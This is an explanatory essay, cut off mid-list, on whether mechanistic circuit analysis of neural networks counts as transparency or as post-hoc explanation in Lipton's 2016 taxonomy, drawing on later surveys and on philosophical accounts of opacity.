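# Is circuit-level reverse engineering of neural networks a form of transparency or of post-hoc explanation?

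## What did the 2016 scheme say, and what is circuit-level reverse engineering?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning concerned with making trained models understandable to people. It is needed because a training algorithm, rather than a person, finds the rule that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an output, such as the word "dog" or a risk of death. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, until the outputs fit a large set of worked examples. The resulting model may be very accurate even though no one can say how it reaches its answers.

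*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the proposed ways of making models interpretable into two families. Transparency is an understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. Post-hoc explanation is information that people extract from a model after training, which often doesn't reveal that mechanism. In 2020, a group at OpenAI published work that is hard to place in this division. They took a trained network apart, connection by connection, to recover the algorithm inside it. Whether this circuit-level reverse engineering counts as transparency or post-hoc explanation depends on the details of both Lipton's scheme and the method.

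### Lipton's two questions

Lipton wrote the paper for a workshop on human interpretability at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. He was responding to the claim, which many researchers then took for granted, that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The credit-scoring company FICO, for example, trained its models with logistic regression, a closely related method, and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs included a person's debt ratio and number of late payments. A deep network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step after each, and a single weight in the middle has no obvious meaning.

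Lipton complained that people who made claims about interpretability rarely said what they meant by "interpretable". He found that the literature used the word for several different ideas, which he sorted into two groups. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?"

He then split transparency according to what it is that a person understands: the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

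Simulatability concerns the whole model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton also gives a more practical version, which requires that someone with the input and the parameters can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A model can meet the practical standard without meeting the strict one. A decision tree may have too many branches to take in at once, but a person could still trace any one prediction along a single short path from root to leaf. What counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but only within the narrow limits of human patience and memory. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

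Decomposability requires that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might correspond to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model to the strength of association between one input and the outcome. A model fails this requirement if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed and mean nothing to a reader. Lipton warns against trusting intuitive weights too far. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives information about old age or weak immunity.

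Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians understand the error surface, meaning how the error varies with the model's parameters, and they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning had no such guarantee in 2016. Its training methods worked, but no one understood why. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

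Human beings can explain their decisions afterwards, and Lipton models the second family, post-hoc explanation, on this ability. A doctor can justify a diagnosis without knowing how her neurons produced it, and the process behind the decision may be separate from the one behind the justification. Post-hoc methods offer something similar for machines. Their practical appeal is that engineers can keep an accurate but opaque model and interpret it afterwards. Lipton lists four common kinds.

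- **Text explanations.** One research team trained a model to play a game and a second model to put the first one's strategy into words. The second model learned from explanations that human players had given, so its sentences could be plausible without describing what the first model was doing.
- **Visualisation.** In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka took a network that classified images, selected some nodes in its hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and altered a picture step by step so that those nodes responded more strongly. For some nodes, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training photographs contained so many animals.
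- **Local explanations.** A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that would most change the output if someone altered them. It holds for that one image only, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.
- **Explanation by example.** A program reports that it classified a tumour as malignant and shows the cases that the model represents as most similar, much as doctors cite case studies.

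Separating these terms mostly resolves the original dispute. Linear models are clearly more algorithmically transparent than deep networks. But they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs, and they lose decomposability when engineers have to process the inputs heavily to get good performance. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs are meaningful. In Lipton's own work on clinical records with David Kale and Randall Wetzel, linear models came close to the performance of a recurrent neural network only by giving up decomposability.

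The two families also require different kinds of proof. Lipton writes that a researcher can show directly that a model has some form of transparency, but someone who offers a post-hoc interpretation has to set an objective and give evidence that the interpretation meets it. He worried that people would tune explanations until they satisfied the audience, and compared this to admissions officers citing "leadership" to disguise racial discrimination. Calling a post-hoc method transparent would therefore excuse researchers from giving evidence that they should have to provide.

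Yet straight after introducing the two questions, Lipton says that the division is useful for organising the subject but "not absolute". His reason is that post-hoc techniques attempt to uncover the significance of various parameters, an aim he classes under transparency. A technique can therefore be post-hoc in its procedure while pursuing what decomposability requires. He does not develop the point. The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that *Communications of the ACM* later printed omits it but keeps the same two questions, three notions and four kinds. That version also adds a complaint that researchers who produced text explanations and visualisations had no rigorous standard for when one was correct.

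### Neurons, features and circuits

Olah, one of the three people behind the dog-face pictures, later looked for the meaning of a network's parameters. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if researchers treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious investigation and spent thousands of hours studying them. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog.

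A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Leaving aside a constant term, the formula is

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ),

where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the outputs of the earlier neurons and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights. The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. The weights are parameters: training sets them and afterwards they stay put. The activations change with every new image.

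Olah and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input, and they call it meaningful if the number tracks a property that a person can name. Sometimes a single neuron represents such a feature. In an early layer of InceptionV1, a family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, so that together they cover the full circle. Other neurons respond to several things that share no underlying property. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and admit that they are a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that no one can examine separately.

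For this reason they define features as directions rather than neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Later researchers have built tools to find useful directions automatically, mainly sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features. The definition has also become stricter. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a structure in the activations as a feature only if it both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model behaves with respect to that concept.

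A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Formally, it is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and connections from the much larger graph of the whole network. Many of the circuits in *Zoom In* have fewer than a dozen features.

A good example is the car detector, a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Its inputs include features from earlier layers that respond to wheels and to windows. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small calculation at every position in the image, and two neurons are connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The weights into the car neuron favour windows at the top of the patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. Someone can read this arrangement from the weights, but only if they know what the earlier features respond to.

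In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of forming a better car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. But superposition also means that a circuit can be easy to interpret in one layer and harder to interpret in the next.

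### How researchers find and test a circuit

In the car example, the researchers began with a neuron and read its weights. In language models, now the main subject of such work, they more often begin with a behaviour and try to work out how the model produces it. Barez and colleagues describe a simple case in which a small language model is given the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token (a word or piece of a word). The model predicts C, because C followed B last time.

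The researcher first needs a score for the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers the right next token to a wrong one. Then comes the search for the components responsible. The standard tool is an intervention called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original input, then runs it again while overwriting the activations of some component S with values from elsewhere, usually from a run on an altered input in which the pattern is broken. Everything downstream of S proceeds as normal. If M is the score, the causal importance of S is

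*s* = M(normal run) − M(run with S overwritten).

A large difference means that the behaviour depended on what S was carrying, while a difference near zero means that the change to S hardly mattered, at least on this input. Researchers can run the same test on a single connection between two components to learn where information travels as well as where it is held.

Large models have far too many connections to test by hand, so researchers use programs such as ACDC. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, overwriting each connection in turn and deleting those whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the candidate circuit. A faster method uses gradients to approximate the effects of all connections at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

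To turn the list of surviving parts into an explanation, someone has to say what the parts do. In a model with only two layers, two attention heads perform the A B C A B task. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C now contains the information that B came before it. At the final B, the head in the second layer uses this information to locate C and raises the probability of C as the next token. Researchers call this second head an induction head. This description is an algorithm that a reader could carry out with pencil and paper.

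A proposed circuit can also be wrong, and researchers test it with further interventions. The circuit is necessary if deleting it makes the behaviour worse, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is overwritten. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models damages the models' ability to use earlier context, which is evidence that the heads are necessary there. Results are generally less clear. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Models often have redundant pathways, and parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

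*Zoom In* tests its curve detectors differently, with seven arguments. For the first four, Olah and colleagues generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got curves; looked at which photographs also made them fire strongly; tested them on artificial curves; and rotated images to check that as one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation started. The other three arguments use the circuit. The incoming weights implement a procedure for detecting curves. The later neurons that receive the output detect shapes that need curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand, based on their account of the procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This last test is the most impressive, because a vague or merely appealing account would not be enough to choose the weights. Olah and colleagues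 argue more generally that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They concede that their arguments do not rule out the neurons also responding to some rare second stimulus, and that the curve circuits contain many smaller weights whose role they do not know.

The first of the seven arguments uses the technique behind the dog-face pictures, which Lipton had listed as a post-hoc method, under visualisation. The circuits programme grew directly out of this technique. Olah and colleagues say that all their work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Mordvintsev's early explorations, and Barez and colleagues also trace circuits back to a series of visualisation studies. An image full of dog faces gives a clue to what a neuron responds to, but the circuits researchers went on to study the weights, which show how the network computes that response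 from simpler ones.

### What "mechanistic" means

People usually call this field mechanistic interpretability, but the word "mechanistic" causes confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses. The narrow technical sense covers work that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of the intermediate steps between input and output. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. The word can refer to any work by a particular research community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety, or to all interpretability research on AI.

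Only the narrow technical sense matters for a comparison with the 2016 scheme, because Lipton's transparency is also about mechanism. This sense excludes studies that only correlate an activation with some property of the input. Some researchers want a still narrower sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head doesn't meet that standard on its own, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern in the first place. Nelson Elhage and others gave the best-known definition in a 2021 paper, where they compare the researcher to a programmer who has only the compiled version of a program, a long string of machine instructions, and tries to work back to readable source code.

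Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has confirmed more than once that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were then the dominant approach in computer vision and under growing suspicion. Lipton uses saliency maps as his example of a local post-hoc explanation. Olah was thus claiming that circuit analysis was something other than post-hoc explanation, even though it can only begin once a network has been trained.

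## Is "post-hoc transparency" a contradiction in terms?

"Post-hoc transparency" is an obvious name for what circuit analysis offers, which is an understanding of a model's mechanism that people gain only by analysing the model after training. The phrase sounds like a contradiction because transparency and post-hoc explanation are the two halves of Lipton's division, and he calls them "competing notions" in his abstract. Whether they exclude each other depends on what "post-hoc" means and on whether transparency belongs to a model or to the people who study it.

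### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", but writers on interpretability use it in at least three ways. They may mean that an explanation is made after training, that it comes from a process separate from the model's own computation, or that it leaves the mechanism hidden. When a second model puts the first one's strategy into words, the result is usually post-hoc in all three senses, so they are easy to confuse.

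Lipton's wording, such as "learned models" and "after-the-fact", mostly supports the temporal meaning of "post-hoc", but one of his own examples fits it badly. Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec built a system to predict users' product ratings and trained it together with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together in reviews. The two models shared internal factors, and training alternated between reducing rating error and making the review text more probable. To explain why a product suited a user, the researchers listed the top words in the matching topics. They read these words after training but had prepared the material for the explanation during it.

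The idea that a post-hoc explanation must come from a separate process has less support. Lipton raises it only as a possibility, in his comparison with human explanations. Some of his examples do involve a second model. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model to a complicated model's predictions around a single input. But a saliency map uses the gradient of the original model's output, and explanation by example compares the original model's hidden activations. Defining post-hoc explanation by separateness would also be too broad, because any explanation in a person's head is separate from the model's computation, even if the person is just reading out the branches of a decision tree.

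The phrase "post-hoc transparency" is a plain contradiction only if post-hoc explanations must leave the mechanism hidden. Lipton describes this as a tendency, not a requirement. He writes that post-hoc explanations "often do not elucidate precisely how a model works", and he admits elsewhere that post-hoc techniques pursue one of the aims of transparency. Making it a requirement would also be strange, because no one could classify a method before finding out whether it worked. A circuit analysis would count as post-hoc only if its account of the mechanism turned out to be wrong.

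Two analyses can both take place after training, yet only one of them may reveal the model's mechanism. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A map that highlighted the label would correctly show which part of the image mattered, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing. When researchers looked inside the trained model, they found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

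### From "transparency" to "intrinsic"

Many later writers replaced Lipton's pair of terms with a different pair, usually called "intrinsic versus post-hoc". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) quotes Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's 2020 version, which contrasts interpreting existing models by post-hoc techniques with designing inherently interpretable ones. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for important decisions.

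The change had already begun in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019), a survey of about 400 contributions to the field. The survey keeps Lipton's three notions of transparency, and its introduction describes transparency as a direct understanding of a model's mechanism. But its list of definitions calls a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable", and it reserves post-hoc explanation for models that are "not transparent by design". These definitions replace Lipton's question of what a person understands about a model with the question of whether the model was understandable to begin with. A circuit account could be perfectly accurate and still not make a network transparent in this sense, because the network was not understandable without the analysis.

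Madsen and colleagues distinguish two paradigms by how the model is designed. In the intrinsic paradigm, engineers build the explanation into the model's architecture. In the post-hoc paradigm, they build the model without regard for explanation, and someone creates explanations after training. Neither definition mentions what the explanation contains. Madsen and colleagues credit the division to Lipton, although his 2016 paper used the word "intrinsically" to say that even simple kinds of model are not interpretable by nature.

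Madsen and colleagues also describe a newer approach, in which engineers train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes accurate for it. The method can be identical to one used in the post-hoc paradigm, but they call this approach "not post-hoc" because the engineers optimised the model with the explanation in mind.

Design and content are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

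| | The account shows the mechanism | The account leaves the mechanism hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers designed the model to be explained** | A compact decision tree | Attention weights over the outputs of a black-box recurrent network |
| **Engineers did not design the model to be explained** | A correct circuit for curve detection in InceptionV1 | A second model's verbal account of the first model's strategy |

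The example at the top right comes from Madsen and colleagues. In some older language models, an attention component takes a weighted sum of intermediate representations, one for each word, and people read the weights as a measure of how much each word matters. But a recurrent network produces those representations, and it can mix information from several words into each one. So a large weight at one position doesn't show that the word there was important. Only the attention component has a readable design, and the explanation also depends on the rest of the model.

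Madsen and colleagues reject both the intrinsic and post-hoc paradigms. They say that intrinsic models tend to be uncompetitive, too specialised for industry, or less interpretable than their designers claim, and that post-hoc methods are repeatedly proposed and then debunked. For example, many studies used probes (small classifiers that try to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations) and concluded that language models had learned grammar. Later work found equally high correlations in untrained models. Madsen and colleagues want researchers to measure whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's logic, whichever paradigm it comes from. Their case against post-hoc methods rests on importance scores, visualisations of neurons, and probes. Circuit researchers also use visualisations, so the criticism affects one of their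 tools, but it doesn't show that an analysis of weights and interventions fails in the same way.

Other critics have attacked the classification itself. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers and found that they shared a distinction between training an explainable model, which some called "transparent model design", and explaining a model after training. Speith objects that something can be transparent without being understandable. If a company publishes all the weights of a deep network, anyone can inspect the network, but most likely no one can understand it. Lipton uses "transparent" differently, to require understanding. Speith also notes that a model of a supposedly explainable type can become a black box if it has too many rules or parameters, and may then need post-hoc methods. Classifying a model by its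 design is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone understands it.

Søgaard (2021) argues in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* that even the timing is unclear. "Post-hoc" means after the prediction when a method explains a single prediction, but after training when a method learns something about the model from a representative sample of data. Søgaard also asks how to classify a probe that researchers train alongside the model during the final pass through the training data. He calls the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc "inherently problematic" and leaves it out of his own taxonomy. These are good reasons not to base a classification on timing, but they matter less for circuit analysis. The researchers who studied InceptionV1 worked on a finished network, so their method was post-hoc on any reasonable reading of "after training".

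### Why the timing may not matter

The simplest argument for post-hoc transparency is that Lipton doesn't say when a person must come to understand the mechanism, either in his definition of transparency or in his three notions of it.

Ordinary regression supports the same conclusion. Before a credit-scoring company trains a regression model, its analysts know that the debt ratio will have a coefficient, but not its size or sign. They read these from the model after training. Nobody thinks this makes the coefficient a post-hoc rationalisation. If reading a model after training ruled out transparency, no learned model could have transparent parameters, because training sets their values.

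Kästner and Crook make a similar point about neural networks. Programmers choose the number of layers, the connections between units and the learning algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability tries to uncover the structure that emerges during training, when components take on specialised roles that the programmers usually didn't anticipate. The circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, which spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, didn't exist before training, so no one could have understood it beforehand.

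The comparison with regression is weak in one respect, though. Analysts know before training that a regression coefficient will multiply the debt ratio, and training only supplies the number. In a neural network, researchers also have to discover what the parts do, because no one decided that a certain group of neurons would detect curves. The comparison therefore shows that people can read parts of a transparent model after training, but not that a model counts as transparent when people have to work out afterwards what its parts are for.

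### A model that hasn't changed

Someone who thinks post-hoc transparency is incoherent can start from the idea that transparency is a property a model either has or lacks. Some of Lipton's language fits this view. He discusses transparency under the heading "Properties of Interpretable Models" and says that if a model "satisfies a form of transparency, this can be shown directly". Suppose a researcher spends a year analysing a network and finds its circuits. She has learned about the network without changing its weights, so on this view, if it was opaque before she began, it must still be opaque.

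Transparency would be far too easy to achieve if a network counted as transparent before anyone understood its mechanism, as someone who defends reverse engineering as a form of transparency might claim. The developers of any network can look up all its parameters, and every step from input to output is arithmetic, so there is always some account of the mechanism to find. If the existence of such an account were enough, no model would be opaque in principle, and a hospital could no longer use the word "transparent" to distinguish a short list of rules from a network with a billion parameters. People would count as transparent too, which Lipton denies, since human brains presumably also have mechanisms that neuroscientists could discover.

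A very small network makes it easier to see what an analysis changes. Suppose that the network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and that its output is always

*y* = 3*a* − 2*b*.

It doesn't compute this directly. It has two hidden units,

*h*₁ = *a* + *b* and *h*₂ = *a* − *b*,

and it combines them as

*y* = 0.5*h*₁ + 2.5*h*₂.

Someone who looks only at the final step sees the weights 0.5 and 2.5. They look arbitrary, and they are even misleading. Both are positive, so nothing suggests that increasing *b* lowers the output. To understand the weights, the reader has to recover how the hidden units mix the inputs:

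*y* = 0.5(*a* + *b*) + 2.5(*a* − *b*) = (0.5 + 2.5)*a* + (0.5 − 2.5)*b* = 3*a* − 2*b*.

If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the hidden units take the values 5 and 3, and the output is 2.5 + 7.5 = 10, which equals 12 − 2. Working this out doesn't change the weights, which already had these roles before the reader knew them.

In the example, the opponent is right that the analysis didn't add a property to the network. But the reader has still learned how the network works. Each line of her account follows from the weights, so it isn't a plausible story added afterwards.

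It also shows that not every discovered account is enough for transparency. Someone could find the formula 3*a* − 2*b* without opening the network, by trying a few inputs and fitting a linear model to the outputs. But the same formula also describes a different network, whose hidden units are *a* and *b* and whose final weights are 3 and −2. The two networks give the same output for every input, but if *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, setting the second hidden unit to zero gives 2.5 in the original network and 12 in the other. A person who knows only the formula can't predict this difference, so she doesn't know the mechanism. If transparency requires knowledge of the intermediate steps, it is much harder to achieve than the objection implies.

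Real networks are even harder to understand because they aren't linear. Suppose each hidden unit replaces a negative total with zero, as the neurons in InceptionV1 do. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the total for *h*₂ is −3, so the network sets *h*₂ to 0. The output is then 2.5, whereas the formula gives −5. The formula now works only for some inputs, and the reader has to know which units are active before she can say what the weights do. In a deep network, the same problem occurs across many layers.

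### Transparent to whom?

The argument about the unchanged model assumes that transparency is a property of the model alone. It fails if transparency is a relation between a model and someone who knows certain things about it. A town can become familiar to a new resident without its streets changing, and a network could become transparent to a researcher in the same way.

Philosophers had already developed a view like this for computer simulations. According to Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, the earliest and most frequently cited definition of opacity is one Paul Humphreys proposed in 2009. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (those that matter for what the person wants to know). Kästner and Crook adopt this definition for neural networks and say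 that a system's opacity depends on a person's interests and on what that person knows at the time. By this standard, the small network was opaque to the reader before she recovered the mixing and transparent to her afterwards, at least if she only wanted to know how it produces its output.

Humphreys also answers the worry that no model would be opaque in principle. He calls a process essentially opaque to someone if it is impossible, given that person's nature, for them to know all the relevant elements. A network could therefore be essentially opaque to human beings even though every weight is available. Greif adds that it is enough for people to have no realistic way to overcome their limits, even if doing so is logically possible.

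Those limits matter a great deal for large programs. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, is concerned with the opaque systems on which scientists depend. A person can in principle trace any program one step at a time, but for a long program this might take more than a lifetime. Even someone who managed it might not understand how the steps work together. For Creel, therefore, access to every step isn't enough for transparency. She divides the knowledge that people might want into three kinds:

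- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, an error that no one could find by reading the code.

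A person can have any one of these without the others. In the small network, someone who knows the values 5, 3 and 10 for one pair of inputs knows about a single run, but may not know what the network does in general. Creel makes a similar point about deep networks. Someone with the weights and a new image could trace the responses of thousands of neurons and predict how the network will classify the image. But without further analysis they wouldn't know why the classification succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency, because they don't understand the algorithm the network has learned. Circuit researchers are trying to understand that algorithm. Lipton's algorithmic transparency, by contrast, is about the training procedure.

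Creel sees no contradiction in gaining transparency after the fact. She discusses LIME as one way to make an existing system more transparent, and she describes it as a way to generate post-hoc explanations. But LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Applied to the small network, it would recover the coefficients 3 and −2 and reveal nothing about *h*₁ and *h*₂. If this counts as transparency, the word covers methods that Lipton deliberately classified as post-hoc. Someone who wants to call circuit analysis a form of transparency and keep Lipton's distinction needs a stricter standard that covers the model's intermediate steps.

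The answer also depends on whether transparency requires actual knowledge or only the ability to acquire it. Creel uses both ideas, defining functional transparency as knowledge of the algorithm but then saying that a system has it when it is "possible to know" the rules. Consider a short decision tree that no one has ever looked at. Anyone could find out how it works in a minute, and most people would probably call it transparent. Lipton's definitions also tend towards ability, since they concern what a person can contemplate or step through. Circuit analysis more easily counts as providing transparency if transparency means actual knowledge, because researchers who correctly describe a mechanism then have that knowledge. If it means ability, there has to be a limit on how much work acquiring the knowledge can take. Lipton sets a limit of "reasonable time" for stepping through a calculation,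 but none for discovering what the parts of a model mean. The four-line analysis of the small network would presumably fall within any such limit, but it is much less clear that thousands of hours of expert work on InceptionV1 would.

Even after that work, the researchers understood only part of the network. Creel criticises Lipton's simulatability on similar grounds. As she reads it, a person might satisfy it by following one path through a program, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and learn almost nothing about the rest. Similarly, someone who understands how InceptionV1 detects curves doesn't yet understand how it recognises dogs. Kästner and Crook accept that knowledge of a network can be partial. They think that networks divide into understandable components to varying degrees, that researchers can discover how far only by trying, and that an explanation can be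 useful without covering every parameter. So anyone who claims post-hoc transparency has to specify which part of the model they mean.

A claim about transparency also has to specify who has the knowledge, and old habits of speech make this easy to forget. Kästner and Crook write that once researchers have captured the learned structure of an opaque system, engineers may be able to rebuild it as a transparent one, which suggests that the original stays opaque. But by their own definition, the original has already become less opaque to the researchers who studied it, though not to a doctor who uses it and has never read their work.

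For this reason, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, although they don't define transparency that way. Kästner and Crook suggest that laypeople may not need to understand a system themselves, because their trust in technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. That may be enough for a patient who only wants to know that the system is safe, but it is less helpful to one who wants to challenge a diagnosis. If the hospital uses a short decision tree, she can check the path that led to her result, but if it relies on a circuit analysis, she probably has to take an expert's word for it.

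## Where do researchers place it?

Researchers classify circuit analysis in three ways. Some count it as a post-hoc method. Others treat it as a separate kind of interpretability, alongside interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation. Still others use "mechanistic interpretability" as the name of a whole field that includes work before, during and after training. They hardly disagree about what circuit researchers do. Most of the disagreement comes from what they mean by "post-hoc" and whether they sort methods by timing, by design or by what an explanation contains.

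### Circuit analysis as a post-hoc method

The case for calling circuit analysis post-hoc is that it starts after training has finished. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) sort explanation methods partly by whether they are built into the model or applied afterwards. They split the second group into model-agnostic methods, which don't depend on the underlying model, and model-specific ones. LIME is model-agnostic, since it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Circuit analysis needs the weights and activations of a particular network, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as "a post-hoc, model-specific approach".

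This is true but not very informative, because the same label fits saliency maps, which Olah wanted to distinguish from circuit analysis.

The label also fits badly with other definitions in the same survey. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define explainability as understanding a system's outputs and interpretability as understanding its internal workings. They associate explainable AI with post-hoc explanations of decisions, and interpretable AI with models that are transparent by design. They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. This is done post hoc, like explainable AI in their account, but it aims to understand internal workings, which they call interpretability. They have no category for understanding the internal workings of a model that wasn't designed to be transparent.

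*What's your Use Case?* (2023) says that post-hoc interpretability of language models often aims for mechanistic interpretations, meaning detailed causal accounts of behaviour. But people may be unable or unwilling to formulate such intricate accounts, let alone evaluate them. The paper therefore proposes breaking the overall goal into smaller causal claims and testing each with a suitable method. For instance, showing that a component is active whenever a behaviour occurs requires different evidence from showing that deleting the component would stop the behaviour. On this view, circuit analysis can be post-hoc without its results being any less mechanistic, but researchers have to support each claim separately.

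Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use the label "post-hoc" more critically. They survey language models designed to be interpretable and contrast these with external tools applied to a trained, fixed model, such as LIME, SHAP (which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs), sparse autoencoders and causal interventions. They object that post-hoc tools only approximate the model's computation, though they accept that this is less true of interventions, which act directly on the model's components. They criticise interventions for producing findings too fine-grained to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

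Gao and colleagues propose a test of causal necessity to separate the two families. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the model's critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. But a circuit of neurons or attention heads from the original network can pass this test, since activation patching checks for this kind of effect. The small network that computes 3*a* − 2*b* can pass too, since changing *h*₂ alters its output and *h*₂ has a clear meaning once someone has worked it out. Under the test, the analysis of that network would count as intrinsic even though no one designed the network to be readable.

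The test is also hard to apply to some models that engineers did design for interpretability. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. This often costs accuracy, so in hybrid versions the answer also depends on other activations:

*y* = *f*(*c*, *z*),

where *c* stands for the named concepts and *z* for activations that have no assigned meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid models blur the line, but they still class them as intrinsic. A model can therefore count as intrinsically interpretable when part of its computation is unreadable, while a well-tested circuit in an ordinary network counts as post-hoc. In practice, they seem to be classifying by design rather than by causal necessity.

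### A third kind of interpretability

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, place mechanistic interpretability outside two older categories, inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. They describe inherently interpretable models as readable by design, and post-hoc methods as explaining a complex model's individual predictions without necessarily revealing the mechanism. In their account, mechanistic researchers try to recover the algorithm a model uses to solve a whole class of problems.

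Kadem and Zheng's main example is attention weights, which many researchers once treated as explanations. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that very different attention patterns could lead to identical predictions. That year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith also found that removing the words with the most attention often had little effect. Kadem and Zheng therefore class the study of attention weights as post-hoc, but experiments in which researchers delete an attention head and measure the change as mechanistic. Paul Michel and others ran such experiments on the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most heads contributed little to its performance.

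Kadem and Zheng distinguish the two kinds of study by whether someone has tested a causal claim. They can't be using "post-hoc" simply to mean "after training", since both kinds take place after training. They also say that their categories can overlap, because a picture of attention weights can stand alone as an observation or help a researcher choose which head to delete.

However, deletion alone is a weak standard for reverse engineering. It can show that a head matters without showing what the head computes. It can also miss important heads. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two components do the same job, removing either may have little effect even though removing both does a lot of damage.

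Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard. They define the field by the kind of explanation its researchers seek, which has to meet four conditions:

- It must be *model-level*, which means that it explains the neural network itself. For a language model, this means explaining why the network gives each possible next token a certain probability. The software around the network, such as search tools or the program that picks a token, is a separate matter.
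- It must be *ontic*, which means that it refers to real things. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off a desk, they have described a chain of causes, but the explanation isn't ontic because there is no aether.
- It must be *causal-mechanistic*, which means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, and "the heart exists to pump blood" states a purpose, but neither gives a mechanism. For a metal rod, the mechanism is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart.
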